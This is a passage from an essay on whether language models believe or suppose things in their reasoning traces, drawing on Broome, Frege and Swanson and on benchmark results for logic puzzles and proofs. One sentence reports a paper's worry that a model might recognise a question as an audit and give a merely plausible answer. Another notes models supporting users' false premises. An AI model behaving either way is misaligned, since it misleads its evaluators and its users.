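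According to the study's abstract, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. The detailed results support a weaker claim. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end, yet the monitor still found such turning points in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. This difference suggests that "wait" often reflects real uncertainty, but a rate about twice as high is far from "almost exclusively".

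The timing was also inconsistent. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as frequent in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times, as one would expect if the model was writing down a change that had already happened. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the turning points seemed to come before the jumps, so the writing may have produced the change. The results varied with window size and threshold, and Boppana and colleagues draw no general conclusion about whether the turning points or the jumps come first.

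The probe predicts the letter the model will eventually choose, which doesn't by itself show that the model believes that answer and is only pretending to reason. Stronger evidence of belief is that the model gives the same answer when forced to answer, and that stopping R1 on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% while keeping 97% of the accuracy. The state that the probe reads does some of what a belief in the answer would do.

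A probe for a model's final answer shows very little about whether the model believes the steps. Priya may have learned the theorem about even squares at school, so that she knows n is even before she starts writing. She can still write out the proof and believe every line that isn't a supposition. A probe for her final answer would read "yes" throughout, but it couldn't show that she believed 4k²+4k+1 is odd, or that she was only supposing n is odd. Other ways of tracking belief during a trace have the same limit. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes two of them, cutting the trace short to ask for the model's confidence and training probes on activations, and both measure belief in the final answer. It adds that a model might recognise the question as an audit and report whatever confidence seemed plausible.

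On Broome's account, the premise-attitudes in reasoning cause a new attitude. So if the model believes the answer from the start, the account awkwardly implies that it isn't reasoning to that answer when it writes out the steps. Similarly, someone who already believes that n is even doesn't acquire that belief by writing lines 1 to 3, so she isn't reasoning to it. She might be reasoning to something else, such as the belief that the theorem has a short proof.

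Evidence on whether models update beliefs as they should is also mixed in other settings. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracks the probability that models assign to the true answer during games of Twenty Questions, and reports that Qwen3 models struggle to update their beliefs.

### Moore's paradox and the norms of assertion

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, since it often rains without my knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The British philosopher G. E. Moore noticed this. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something represents herself as believing it. The oddness disappears when she isn't asserting, as in "Suppose it is raining and I don't believe it."

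Moore's paradox provides a fairly good test of which lines in a trace read as assertions. "Suppose n is odd, though I don't believe it" makes sense because its first clause is a supposition, but "36 is even, but I don't believe it" doesn't, because its first clause is an assertion. A model that wrote the trace might be able to apply this test too.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 recent models understand Moore's paradox. They selected 200 plain model-generated statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added an ending to each: "but I don't believe that" (Moorean), "but that's okay" (sensible) or "but it isn't" (contradictory). The models judged whether each sentence made sense when said by a character called Robin. Overall, they ranked the Moorean sentences between the sensible ones and the contradictions, as people do.

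The models weren't just matching a memorised string, because rewording the sentences didn't make them more acceptable. Acceptance also depended on how Robin was using the words. When she read the first part aloud from a worksheet and added her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. For ordinary sentences, the classroom setting raised acceptance by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off.

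In a harder test, the researchers described Robin's evidence and beliefs in twelve situations and had each model rate how likely she was to say various things. Most models' ratings had her follow a belief norm, which is to assert only what you believe. If Robin has seen the inspection report for a glass skywalk but can't shake the feeling that it will give way, these models rated her likely to say that it isn't safe. Separately, the researchers told the models that Robin had said the Moorean sentence and asked which situation she was probably in. A listener who reasoned about Robin would pick only situations in which she would say it. Most models also picked situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, she wouldn't, and they did so more often with reasoning switched on.

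The traces suggest why. When the sentence appeared without a story, the model rejected it in about 70% of them by appealing to a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. None of the traces went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly say. Zheng and colleagues treat the traces as behaviour, not as evidence of the mechanism behind it, and note that larger proprietary models might do better. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

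Even a perfect score would not show that the models have beliefs, because the task was to judge Robin. A model could know that asserting requires believing without having any beliefs to assert, just as someone can know what a wedding vow commits people to without being married. Philosophers still disagree about whether a model can make assertions.

"Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact", a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, should be read with the same care. It concerns a model's grasp of the concept of belief, but a small child who has never thought about the difference between believing and knowing still believes that there is a biscuit in the tin. In Dietrich and Staras's terms, these studies test how well models reason about attitudes, while the question raised by chain-of-thought is whether models reason in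 them.

### Attitudes held only while thinking

Real reasoning traces often contain lines like "so maybe the answer is 7". Someone who writes this hasn't concluded that the answer is 7 and isn't supposing it for the sake of argument. The philosopher Julia Staffel calls such attitudes transitional. People hold them only while they are still thinking, and replace them with terminal attitudes when they reach a conclusion.

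The difference depends on more than confidence. A detective who has interviewed two of five witnesses may already be 90% sure that the gardener did it, but the question is still open for her, so she interviews the others. If she were equally confident at the end of the case, she might make the arrest.

Broome introduced marks because two attitudes to the same content, such as intending to raise money and believing that you will raise it, can lead to different conclusions. By that standard, "so maybe the answer is 7" probably doesn't need a new mark, because the "maybe" can go into the content, giving ⟨the answer may be 7; belief⟩. Someone with that belief can sensibly check 7 but can't sensibly submit it as the answer, which is how a tentative answer should be treated.

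A harder case is a trace that contains the flat statement "So the answer is 7" and then, on the next line, "Wait". The statement has no "maybe" that could be read as part of its content. Perhaps the model believed that the answer was 7 and changed its mind. But a reasoner normally stops once she believes she has the answer. If she is still thinking, she checks it even when she has seen nothing wrong. In the study of backtracking and confidence described earlier, models often wrote a word like "Wait" after proposing an answer, and their confidence in a proposal could vary separately from their commitment to it. That looks more like ⟨the answer is 7; transitional⟩ than like a long series of beliefs, each lasting one line. It isn't proof, since a model could also have learned the habit of writing "Wait" in training.

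Staffel's distinction also casts some doubt on forced answers as a measure of belief. If an exam ends while Priya is halfway through a problem, she may write 7 as her best guess, although she would otherwise have kept working. Similarly, when a model's trace is cut off and it has to give a letter, the letter could reflect a transitional attitude that the model would have abandoned if it had kept reasoning. The probe can't settle this either, because it was trained to predict the final letter, not whether the model had finished deliberating. An agent with real tools would give better evidence, because one could see whether it sends the payment as soon as it has written "so the amount is £700" or only after checking.

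## How reasoning from a supposition differs

The writer only supposes "n is odd" in line 1 of the trace, so it is never a candidate for belief, unlike a tentative answer such as "maybe it's 7".

Broome's standard example of reasoning contains no supposition. As McHugh and Way present it, you say to yourself that if it is raining the snow will melt, that it is raining, and so that the snow will melt, and you believe all three. Broome's rules for modus ponens and for reasoning from ends to means also start from contents that the reasoner believes or intends. In lines 1 and 2 of the trace, the writer goes from "n is odd" to "n² is odd" without believing either.

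But Broome introduced marks so that his account could cover attitudes other than belief, and it seems natural to add one more:

from ⟨p; supposition⟩ and ⟨if p then q; belief⟩, derive ⟨q; supposition⟩.

Whether this rule works depends on what supposing is. It may also be unnecessary, if beliefs alone can account for lines 1 and 2.

### What it is to suppose something

Many accounts of supposing go back to a footnote by Frank Ramsey, published in 1931. Ramsey says that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and both are unsure about p, they add p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue about q on that basis. Swanson, in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, finds the same idea in several later philosophers and calls it the standard analysis. On this analysis, someone who supposes something adds it temporarily to the propositions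 she accepts, and reasons as she would if she believed it. To accept a proposition, in this sense, is to treat it as true for some reason. For example, you might accept that it is raining for the sake of a conversation, because your friend is sure of it and you don't want an argument.

Swanson raises a problem from Moore's paradox. Priya can't sensibly assert "It's raining, but I don't accept that it is", but she can easily suppose it. She might think, "Suppose it's raining and I don't accept that it is. Then I won't look for my umbrella, and I'll get wet." On the standard analysis, she now accepts that it is raining and also accepts that she doesn't accept this. But people generally suppose things consciously and on purpose, so she knows what she is doing and therefore accepts that she does accept that it is raining. She therefore accepts a contradiction, although what she supposed was not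 contradictory.

Swanson's solution is that people keep acceptances apart when they have no shared reason for holding them. Priya accepts the contents of her supposition in order to reason from them. Her only reason for accepting that she accepts them is that she has noticed she is supposing. Her older beliefs, such as that rain makes people wet, remain available because one of her reasons for holding them is to reason from suppositions. Swanson thinks this separation happens in every act of supposing, because otherwise there would be no difference between asking you to suppose that it is raining and asking you to suppose that it is raining and that you believe it.

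Swanson's analysis deals only with suppositions that are consistent with what the person already accepts. Line 1 of the trace supposes that n is odd, which is inconsistent with n² being even. Robert Stalnaker, whom Swanson quotes, says that to evaluate a conditional you should add the "if" part to your beliefs and then make whatever adjustments consistency requires. That works if Priya wants to know what would happen if she were in Leeds on Friday, since she has to set aside her belief that she will be at her desk in York. But it doesn't work for the proof. If the writer set aside "n² is even" while she supposed that n is odd, she would never reach a contradiction, and she would learn nothing about n. In a proof by contradiction, she has to keep accepting the claim that her supposition conflicts with.

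Some philosophers think that supposing isn't an attitude of its own. Peter Langland-Hassan argued in a 2020 book that we can explain it through more familiar states, such as judgements. If he is right, Broome's account may not need a new mark. In *Thinking About Supposition*, Strohminger objects with an example of three people who are asked to suppose that it will rain tomorrow, and do so. One of them, Peter, goes on to judge that if it rains, the baseball game will be delayed. Amy thinks the game will go ahead, or has no view about it. Bence supposes that it will rain and stops there, forming no new belief. All three have supposed the same thing, so supposing it can't consist in Peter's judgement about the game.

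Langland-Hassan could reply that supposing consists of different things in different people. Strohminger thinks this makes such explanations too easy to give, since we could equally say that somebody's desire for coffee consists in her belief that there is coffee nearby, whenever she happens to have that belief. Strohminger is less sure what to say about the proposal that supposing that it will rain is just thinking about the possibility that it will, since even Bence seems to do that. But she doubts that anyone thinks about a possibility without supposing anything. If nobody does, thinking about a possibility can't be a more basic state that explains supposing.

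Bence's case is good evidence that supposing isn't believing, but it doesn't show that Peter needs more than beliefs to reach his conclusion about the game. The trace is more like Peter's case than Bence's.

### Frege's restriction on premises

Frege held that to infer something is to judge it true on the basis of other things one has already judged true. He therefore thought that nobody can infer anything from a supposition. *Frege, the self-consciousness of judgement, and the indefinability of truth* (2021) quotes him as writing, "A mere thought, which is not recognized as true, cannot be a premise."

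Scholars disagree about how much this rules out. Some take Frege to mean that people can only judge what is true, a view Michael Dummett thought too absurd to attribute to Frege. The 2021 paper suggests that Frege was describing judgement from the judger's own point of view, so someone who judges that p takes herself to be recognising a truth, though other people may see that she is wrong. This disagreement doesn't affect line 1. The writer doesn't take herself to recognise that n is odd, so "n is odd" can't be her premise on any of these readings.

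Someone who agrees with Frege can still make sense of the proof by treating lines 1 and 2 as a single conditional statement. "Suppose" and "then" do the same job as "if" and "then", and the algebra becomes a series of beliefs:

1. If n is odd, then n = 2k+1 for some whole number k.
2. If n = 2k+1, then n² = 4k²+4k+1.
3. If n² = 4k²+4k+1, then n² is odd.
4. So if n is odd, n² is odd.

The writer believes all of these. To get from the first three to the fourth, she needs only a rule about beliefs: from ⟨if p then q; belief⟩ and ⟨if q then r; belief⟩, derive ⟨if p then r; belief⟩. She can then use the result as a premise in line 3 of the trace. Broome's account applies unchanged, and the flat statement "which is odd" isn't strange, since it is only the end of an "if" sentence.

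Nolan (2022), in *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, defends a view of everyday supposing that suits this reading. He is responding to Timothy Williamson, who thinks people mainly judge a conditional by supposing its first part, working out the consequences, and seeing whether they accept the second part on that supposition. Nolan explores the opposite order, in which people use conditionals they already accept to decide what follows from a supposition. In his example, a bank robber asks the rest of the group to suppose that one of them gets caught. "Then we are all in danger" is a sensible answer, but "Then we can escape using inflatable pterodactyls" isn't, because the robbers don't believe that they can do that if one of them gets caught. Nolan accepts that neither order is the only one people use.

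### Inference without belief

Beliefs in conditionals probably can't explain all reasoning from suppositions, because people can acquire some of those beliefs by reasoning from suppositions. Rosa, in *Knowledge grounded on pure reasoning*, asks how anybody could come to know that all red things are coloured. One way is to take an arbitrary thing, suppose that it is red, and conclude that it is coloured. If this step already required the belief that all red things are coloured, nobody could acquire the belief this way. The writer of the trace may remember from school that odd numbers have odd squares, but she may instead be working it out for the first time in line 2.

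Believing a conditional is also different from being able to make the inference. Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, discusses the story in which the mathematician G. H. Hardy told Srinivasa Ramanujan that he had come in a cab with a dull number, 1729. Ramanujan answered that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Hlobil imagines that Ramanujan saw this in a single step. Hardy could take Ramanujan's word that if the number is 1729, it has this property, and then reach the same conclusion by modus ponens, but he would be using two premises where Ramanujan used one. Similarly, a student who has memorised that odd numbers have odd squares believes the conditional, but she hasn't done what the writer does in line 2.

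Hlobil counts inferences under a supposition as inferences, so he accepts that an inference needn't end in belief. He thinks that to judge is to attach a force to one content, and that to infer is to attach another kind of force to a whole argument, premises and conclusion together. If you attach this force to an argument and believe its premises, you can't fail to believe its conclusion, and a similar constraint applies when you only suppose the premises. On this view, the writer of line 2 makes the same inference as somebody who has read that n is odd and believes it, though only the second person ends up believing that n² is odd. Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* also allows for inferences that begin from suppositions and end in accepting a proposition without believing it.

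Part of the disagreement with Frege is about the word "inference". Van der Schaar (2018) argues in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* that Frege should have distinguished inference from demonstration. A demonstration requires premises that the reasoner knows. An inference can take her from known premises to a known conclusion, but she can also draw one from an assumption. On Broome's account, the disagreement is also substantive, because reasoning operates on the reasoner's own attitudes. If line 2 is a piece of reasoning in its own right, the writer must have some attitude to "n is odd" and some attitude to "n² is odd".

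### What a mark of supposition leaves out

We can't simply mark both contents with "supposition", because the writer supposed only one of them. Nolan points out that drawing consequences from a supposition is different from adding to it. If you suppose that London Zoo acquires a woolly mammoth, you can also suppose that it acquires a velociraptor, but this doesn't follow from its acquiring the mammoth. The proof depends on this difference. If "n² is odd" were a separate supposition, its conflict with "n² is even" would only show that this supposition was false, and n could still be odd. The conflict refutes "n is odd" because the writer derived "n² is odd" from it.

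It gets harder when two suppositions are open at once. Take a problem in which m and n are whole numbers and their product, mn, is even:

1. Suppose n is odd.
2. Then n² is odd.
3. Suppose m is odd too.
4. Then mn is odd.
5. But mn is even, so m is not odd.

After line 5 the writer has finished with the supposition about m, but the one about n is still open. She can still use line 2, which depends only on n, but not line 4, which depends on both. If she had just marked both lines "supposition", she couldn't tell from the marks which one to keep. Rosa says that conclusions of this kind are "attached" to a supposition or a series of suppositions, and a plain mark doesn't record which ones.

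Discharge is a problem for Broome's rules because they take a list of marked contents as their premises. Someone who supposes that the zoo acquires a mammoth, and then that it acquires a velociraptor, has two contents marked "supposition", but she can't conclude that if the zoo acquires a mammoth, it acquires a velociraptor. The writer of the trace also has two contents with that mark, and she can conclude that if n is odd, n² is odd, because she derived the second from the first. The rule for discharge would therefore have to take a whole derivation as its input.

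If Crispin Wright is right, discharge fits Broome's form after all. As Rosa reports it, Wright thinks that when we prove a conditional by deriving its second part from its first, our conclusion rests on a judgement that the derivation was valid. That judgement could be an ordinary premise with the mark "belief". Rosa accepts this for people doing formal proofs, who usually write down the rule they used at each line, but not for ordinary reasoners. Rosa's example is Ana, who is pregnant with twins she has already named Andy and Beacon. Ana supposes that Andy will be born first, concludes that he will be slightly older, and infers that if he is born first, he will be slightly older. To judge that her derivation was valid, she would need a concept of validity and would have to think about her own reasoning. Knowing the conditional is much easier. Broome rejects one sort of linking belief for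 a similar reason, so he would probably agree with Rosa.

Broome's reply to Pettit suggests a different solution. He grants that reasoners implicitly believe that their premises imply their conclusion, and he thinks this belief may consist in their disposition to derive the conclusion from the premises. If so, perhaps the writer already believes implicitly that if n is odd, n² is odd, and makes the belief explicit by working through line 2. Broome doesn't insist on this idea, and remarks that the implicit belief would lack some features of a typical belief, such as a disposition to assert its content when asked. Discharge could add that disposition. This solution extends his view, and it works only if the disposition people use when they reason from beliefs also operates when they reason from suppositions. Rosa reports that Williamson and Ian Rumfitt think something like this is true. Someone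 who can go from believing that no cats are robots to believing that no robots are cats can take the same step from a supposition.

When the writer concludes that n is not odd, she also stops supposing that it is. But Broome's rules only add attitudes, and he doubts that anyone can reason to the absence of one. He gives this example: "The climate is warming. So, I don't believe the climate is not warming." This is bad reasoning, because the state of the climate doesn't settle what the speaker believes. *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)* replies that some sentences express a lack of belief without reporting it. Suppose someone finds a bear's footprints in a shop that has been broken into, and concludes that the culprit came from the local zoo, which she thinks has the only bear for miles. Then she remembers that the local circus has one too, and says, "So it didn't necessarily come from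 the zoo." Her reasoning is good, and she would be insincere in saying this if she still believed that the bear came from the zoo.

The example is convincing for beliefs, but "So n is not odd" expresses a new belief, not the end of a supposition, and it is hard to think of an English sentence that would express the end of a supposition as a conclusion. "Now drop that assumption" is only an instruction. Perhaps people don't need to reason their way out of a supposition. Bence had no particular reason to stop supposing that it would rain, and he did nothing wrong by stopping. It would have been wrong to drop a well-supported belief that way.

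### Jaśkowski's numbered prefixes

In 1934 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published a notation for logic that shows, in front of every line, which suppositions are open. The letter S introduces a supposition, and a supposition made inside another gets a longer number. The argument about m and n would look like this, with English in place of his logical symbols:

| Prefix | Line |
|---|---|
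| 1. S | n is odd |
| 1. | n² is odd |
| 1.1. S | m is odd |
| 1.1. | mn is odd |
| none | mn is even |
| 1. | m is not odd |
| none | if n is odd, m is not odd |

Once the writer has finished with the supposition numbered 1.1, she can't use any line with that prefix, but she can still use "n² is odd". The system is slightly stricter than necessary. If she had written "n² is odd" after supposing that m is odd, it would have had the prefix 1.1, so she couldn't use it later, even though it doesn't depend on m.

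Broome's marks could work in a similar way. Instead of "supposition", the mark could be acceptance together with a list of the suppositions that it rests on, as in ⟨n² is odd; accepted given that n is odd⟩. If Γ and Δ stand for lists of suppositions, modus ponens becomes:

from ⟨p; accepted given Γ⟩ and ⟨if p then q; accepted given Δ⟩, derive ⟨q; accepted given Γ and Δ⟩.

The rule for discharge would be:

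from ⟨q; accepted given Γ and p⟩, derive ⟨if p then q; accepted given Γ⟩.

Discharging the supposition now needs only one marked content, because the mark already records the part of the derivation that matters. The writer doesn't have to give anything up either, and can still accept after the proof that n² is odd given that n is odd. This is convenient for a language model, which can't delete line 1 once it has written it.

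The new marks also deal with "n² is even", which comes from the prompt and isn't quite a belief. If we put it on the list too, the model accepts "n is not odd" given that n² is even. Discharging it leaves nothing on the list and gives the general claim that if n² is even, n is not odd, which a person could simply believe.

A drawback of these marks is that they have contents inside them, so there would be a different mark for every possible supposition. Broome's marks are types of attitude, and there should not be infinitely many types. One answer is that there is only one attitude here, acceptance, which people sometimes hold conditionally. Beevers discusses a rule of this kind, which Williamson thinks people use to assess conditionals: take an attitude to "if P, Q" just in case you take it to Q on the supposition of P. This doesn't bring back the Frege-Geach problem, because the lists contain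 propositions and no attitude appears inside an "if" clause.

### Whether supposing comes cheap

Someone who doubts that language models believe anything may still accept that they suppose things. People can suppose almost anything when asked, as Peter, Amy and Bence did, but they can't believe something just because somebody asks them to. Stalnaker, in a passage that Swanson quotes, says that speakers who suppose something don't present it as something they believe, and that we can't criticise a supposition for being false. Shanahan's main reason for denying beliefs to a bare language model was that it can't check what it writes against the world, but supposing that n is odd doesn't require checking anything. So when a model writes "Suppose n is odd" at the right point in a proof, it may seem to have done everything that supposing requires.

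But a few lines of code could also print "suppose", followed by whatever the user typed, and then stop. Strohminger counts Bence as having supposed that it would rain, even though he also stopped immediately.

Bence presumably differs from the script in what he could have done next. If somebody had asked him about the baseball game, he could have worked out an answer from what he knows about baseball and rain. The standard analysis requires this ability, because it holds that to suppose something is to reason as you would if you believed it. Swanson also quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who describes supposing as a provisional revision of belief, in which a person changes her other opinions as little as she can. A system with no opinions has nothing to revise, so anyone who thinks that models have no beliefs can't grant them suppositions on this analysis. She might do better to say that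 supposing only requires accepting some propositions, which means treating them as true for some reason. A model that uses earlier lines as premises at least appears to do that.

In some ways supposing is more demanding than believing. While she is asleep, Priya still believes that platypuses lay eggs, but she no longer supposes that n is odd. If supposing is normally conscious and intentional, as Swanson says, crediting a model with it is at least as hard as crediting a model with consciousness and intention. The fact that people can suppose things at will doesn't help much either, because doing so requires a will.

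Reasoning from a supposition also seems to require the reasoner to keep track of what she is doing. Siegel describes someone in a post office queue who is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. She is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, her expression and how she handles the packages, but she couldn't say so. Siegel thinks this is still inference. Perhaps it is, but nobody could finish a proof by contradiction this way, because the writer has to know which supposition the contradiction refutes.

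Keeping track isn't enough either. A proof checker, software that verifies formal proofs, keeps perfect records of which lines depend on which assumptions, yet few people would say that it supposes anything. It can only apply the definitions and rules that people give it, so if we gave it the supposition that it will rain tomorrow, it couldn't derive anything about the baseball game unless somebody had written the relevant facts in its formal language. A language model can usually give a sensible answer about the game, as Bence could have. In that respect it is more like him than the proof checker is, although the proof checker is far less likely to lose track of the supposition.

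## How well language models keep suppositions apart from beliefs

An experimenter can test whether a language model loses track of its suppositions without first settling what supposing is. Someone who keeps her suppositions apart from her beliefs can reason from a premise she thinks false without stopping to correct it. She also discharges each supposition correctly, and afterwards no longer relies on it or on anything she derived from it. These abilities show in a person's written work, so they can show in a model's.

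### A puzzle with knights and knaves

On a certain island, every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. You meet two of them, A and B. A says, "We are both knaves", and B says nothing. The logician Raymond Smullyan made puzzles of this kind popular with a book in 1978. A careful solution to this one goes:

1. Suppose A is a knight.
2. Then A's statement is true, so A is a knave and B is a knave.
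3. But A can't be both a knight and a knave, so A is not a knight. A is a knave.
4. So A's statement is false, and at least one of them is a knight.
5. A isn't, so B is.

If the writer loses track of her supposition, the mistake will probably show in her answer about B. "B is a knave" in line 2 rests on the supposition that A is a knight, so she has to drop it at line 3. If she keeps it, she will answer that both are knaves, which can't be true, because A's statement would then be true and knaves don't tell the truth. Her answer about A is less informative, because "A is a knave" appears in line 2 under the supposition and in line 3 without it. A writer who wrongly kept everything from line 2 would still be right about A.

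*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) includes a faulty trace from a very small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. In the puzzle, Owen says that Penelope is a knight if and only if she is a knave, and Penelope says that Owen is not a knave. Owen's statement can't be true, so he is a knave, and Penelope is one too, because she says he isn't. The model writes early on that Penelope can't be both a knight and a knave. It then works out that if she is a knight, Owen is too, so his statement must be true. That contradiction should have made the model drop the supposition that Penelope is a knight. Instead, it answers that both are knights and calls this "the only consistent scenario".

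In its answer, the model treats "Penelope is a knight" as established, although in the trace it had introduced this with an "if" and then reached a contradiction. But it had also explained "if and only if" wrongly at the start, so perhaps it never recognised Owen's statement as impossible. One trace isn't enough to tell whether the model lost track of a supposition or misunderstood a phrase.

### Early tests on puzzles and marbles

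Mondorf and Plank's *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) introduced TruthQuest, a test of 2,400 such puzzles. Each has three to six characters and exactly one solution, and a model gets credit only if it identifies every character correctly. Guessing succeeds about 13% of the time with three characters and 2% with six. The best of the six open models tested was Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Among the puzzles with the simplest statements, it solved 29% of those with three characters and 10% of those with six. When given eight worked examples with written reasoning, it solved 60% and 20%.

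Two students read 360 of the responses and looked for six kinds of error: misquoting a statement, assuming that a statement is true, mixing up knights and knaves, misjudging what follows from a false statement, concluding something without a reason, and contradicting an earlier conclusion without comment. The smaller Llama 3 model made many kinds of error. When the larger one had seen worked examples, most of its errors were about what follows from a false statement. In the puzzle about A and B, an example would be concluding that both are knights because "We are both knaves" is false.

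None of the six kinds covers using a supposition after it has been discharged. Self-contradiction comes closest, but the students often disagreed about it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.53 depending on the model and prompt, compared with 0.70 overall (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Perhaps it is hard to distinguish a model that contradicts itself from one that has moved on to another supposition. A trace that contains "B is a knave" and later "B is a knight" could be an example of either.

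A few months earlier, Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, had studied how models approach such problems. They gave five open models 12 problems about coloured marbles in a box, taken from a 2002 psychology experiment by Van der Henst and colleagues, and had students classify all 300 responses. One strategy is to suppose that there is a pink marble, for example, and trace what follows. Another is to build a chain of conditionals, such as "if pink, then olive; if olive, then brown; if brown, then not black". The largest Llama 2 model supposed something in 45% of its responses and built a chain in 50%. It used both strategies on the same problem in two random runs.

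These strategies match two readings of lines 1 and 2 of the five-line trace, as an inference from a supposition or as a series of conditionals that the writer believes. Only the first reading requires an attitude of supposing. In a model, the difference might only be whether it happened to generate "let's say" or "if" near the start of the answer. There is some evidence that the difference goes beyond wording, because Mistral-7B tended to reason soundly when it built chains but often went wrong when it followed suppositions. However, it built chains in only about six of its 60 responses.

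Models that followed suppositions typically stopped too early or supposed something that didn't help. The accuracy of the models' answers was a poor measure of their reasoning. The smallest Llama 2 model got 47% of the answers right, about what guessing would give, since half of the conclusions did follow, but the students found no sound arguments in its responses.

### What reasoning models score, and what a right answer shows

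Reasoning models do much better on knights and knaves. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested several models on puzzles with two to eight people. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, averaged 94% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 81%, though OpenAI's older o1 averaged only 42%. Even with eight people, where a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right, o3-mini scored 83%. These scores date from early 2025, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since.

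Xie and colleagues also trained a small model by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, and its average rose from 19% to 89%. They rewarded the format and the final answer, much as DeepSeek did. But in these puzzles, rewarding only the answer still gives the model some incentive to keep track of its suppositions, because carrying one over often makes the answer wrong, as it does for B.

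But a right answer doesn't require any supposing. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) explains that software can represent each person as a variable that is true or false, and each statement as a constraint. A's statement has to be true if A is a knight and false if A is a knave, so a program only has to check four rows:

| A | B | Is "We are both knaves" true? | Does the row fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
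| knight | knight | no | no, a knight has lied |
| knight | knave | no | no, a knight has lied |
| knave | knight | no | yes |
| knave | knave | yes | no, a knave has told the truth |

The program never derives anything from "A is a knight", and it has no supposition to discharge. A model could do the same in words.

Formal proofs are a stricter test, because a proof has to show where each supposition begins and ends. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had 24 models write proofs in a very small formal language. To suppose something, a model writes "assume", then the formula, then an opening bracket. The closing bracket discharges the supposition and leaves a conditional. Software checks that each step uses only premises, open suppositions, and conclusions that are still available. Half of the basic task's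 400 problems have no premises, so the obvious first step is a supposition.

Models often make small mistakes in a notation they have just learned, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored the proofs twice. A strict checker accepted only perfect proofs, while a tolerant one fixed errors such as missing brackets but still rejected steps that don't follow.

| Model | Tolerant checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
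| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 60% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% |

These scores combine proofs by contradiction with other proofs, but one of the printed problems does need a contradiction. The model must show that A is false by supposing A and going through two cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained this strategy correctly in English, but its formal proof failed on the third line, where it had grouped a long "and" formula the wrong way. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this a trivial error in a sound proof. The strongest models still do badly on the benchmark's hardest tasks, which also include long combinatorial problems.

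If a model lost track of a supposition, it would take steps relying on a formula that is no longer available. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider such errors the most properly logical ones. But the category also includes steps that rely on formulas the model never derived, so its frequency doesn't show how often a model kept using a supposition after discharging it.

They also found that models write faulty steps in proofs but reject the same steps when they see them in isolation. This is only a sign of a mistake, though using a claim inside an argument and rejecting it outside looks like a sign of supposing, as with the lawyer who argues from her client's innocence. A better sign of supposing is that the model also gives the claim up at the right point and draws the right conclusion from doing so.

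Claude Opus 4.5 keeps suppositions apart from beliefs almost every time on the basic task, so its suppositions have a functional role of their own. It can use a supposed formula inside the brackets but not afterwards, and it can derive a conditional from it. I don't think this shows that the model has an attitude of supposing. The brackets record which suppositions are open, so the notation fills some of that role. The role is also narrow, whereas Bence could have used the supposition that it would rain to think about baseball or about whether to take an umbrella, and could have dropped it when he lost interest. On Broome's account, a conscious reasoner would also have to be aware of the content as supposed, and a correct proof is no evidence of that awareness.

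### Premises that the model takes to be false

Knights-and-knaves puzzles don't test whether a model can reason from a premise it rejects, because nobody has prior beliefs about whether A is a knight. Mondorf and Plank renamed the knights and knaves "jabbas" and "tettes", and it made no real difference to the scores.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by telling models to reason only from an argument's premises and ignore the facts. Some conclusions were true in the real world and others were false, so a valid argument might conclude that all cats are Siamese. Averaged over 11 models and six datasets, accuracy was 72% when the conclusion matched real-world facts and 58% when it didn't. Most of the models were ordinary chatbots from 2024, though o3-mini was among them.

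The gap was small on modus ponens but exceeded 30 percentage points on some forms with negation, such as "p or q; not p; so q". Making the arguments longer didn't widen it much, which suggests that the models weren't simply losing track of the steps.

Joishy and colleagues found that it helped to ask the model whether the conclusion was factually believable before asking whether it followed. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised overall accuracy by 4. Since only the text passes from one step of a model to the next, it makes sense that writing "this is false in fact" would help to keep the fact apart from the supposition.

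A model also has to recognise when it should not go along with a false premise. If a user asks why vaccines cause a disease that they don't cause, the user is taking the claim for granted, not supposing it, so a good answer corrects it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested recent models on questions that take claims for granted. Reasoning made them slightly more accurate, by 2–11% on average, but when a model endorsed a claim, it tended to recall evidence for that claim in its trace. A model that always accepted the user's premises would do badly on this test and well on arguments about Siamese cats. It would be interesting to give models the same false sentence once after "suppose" and once as something the user believes.

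### Validity and plausibility inside the model

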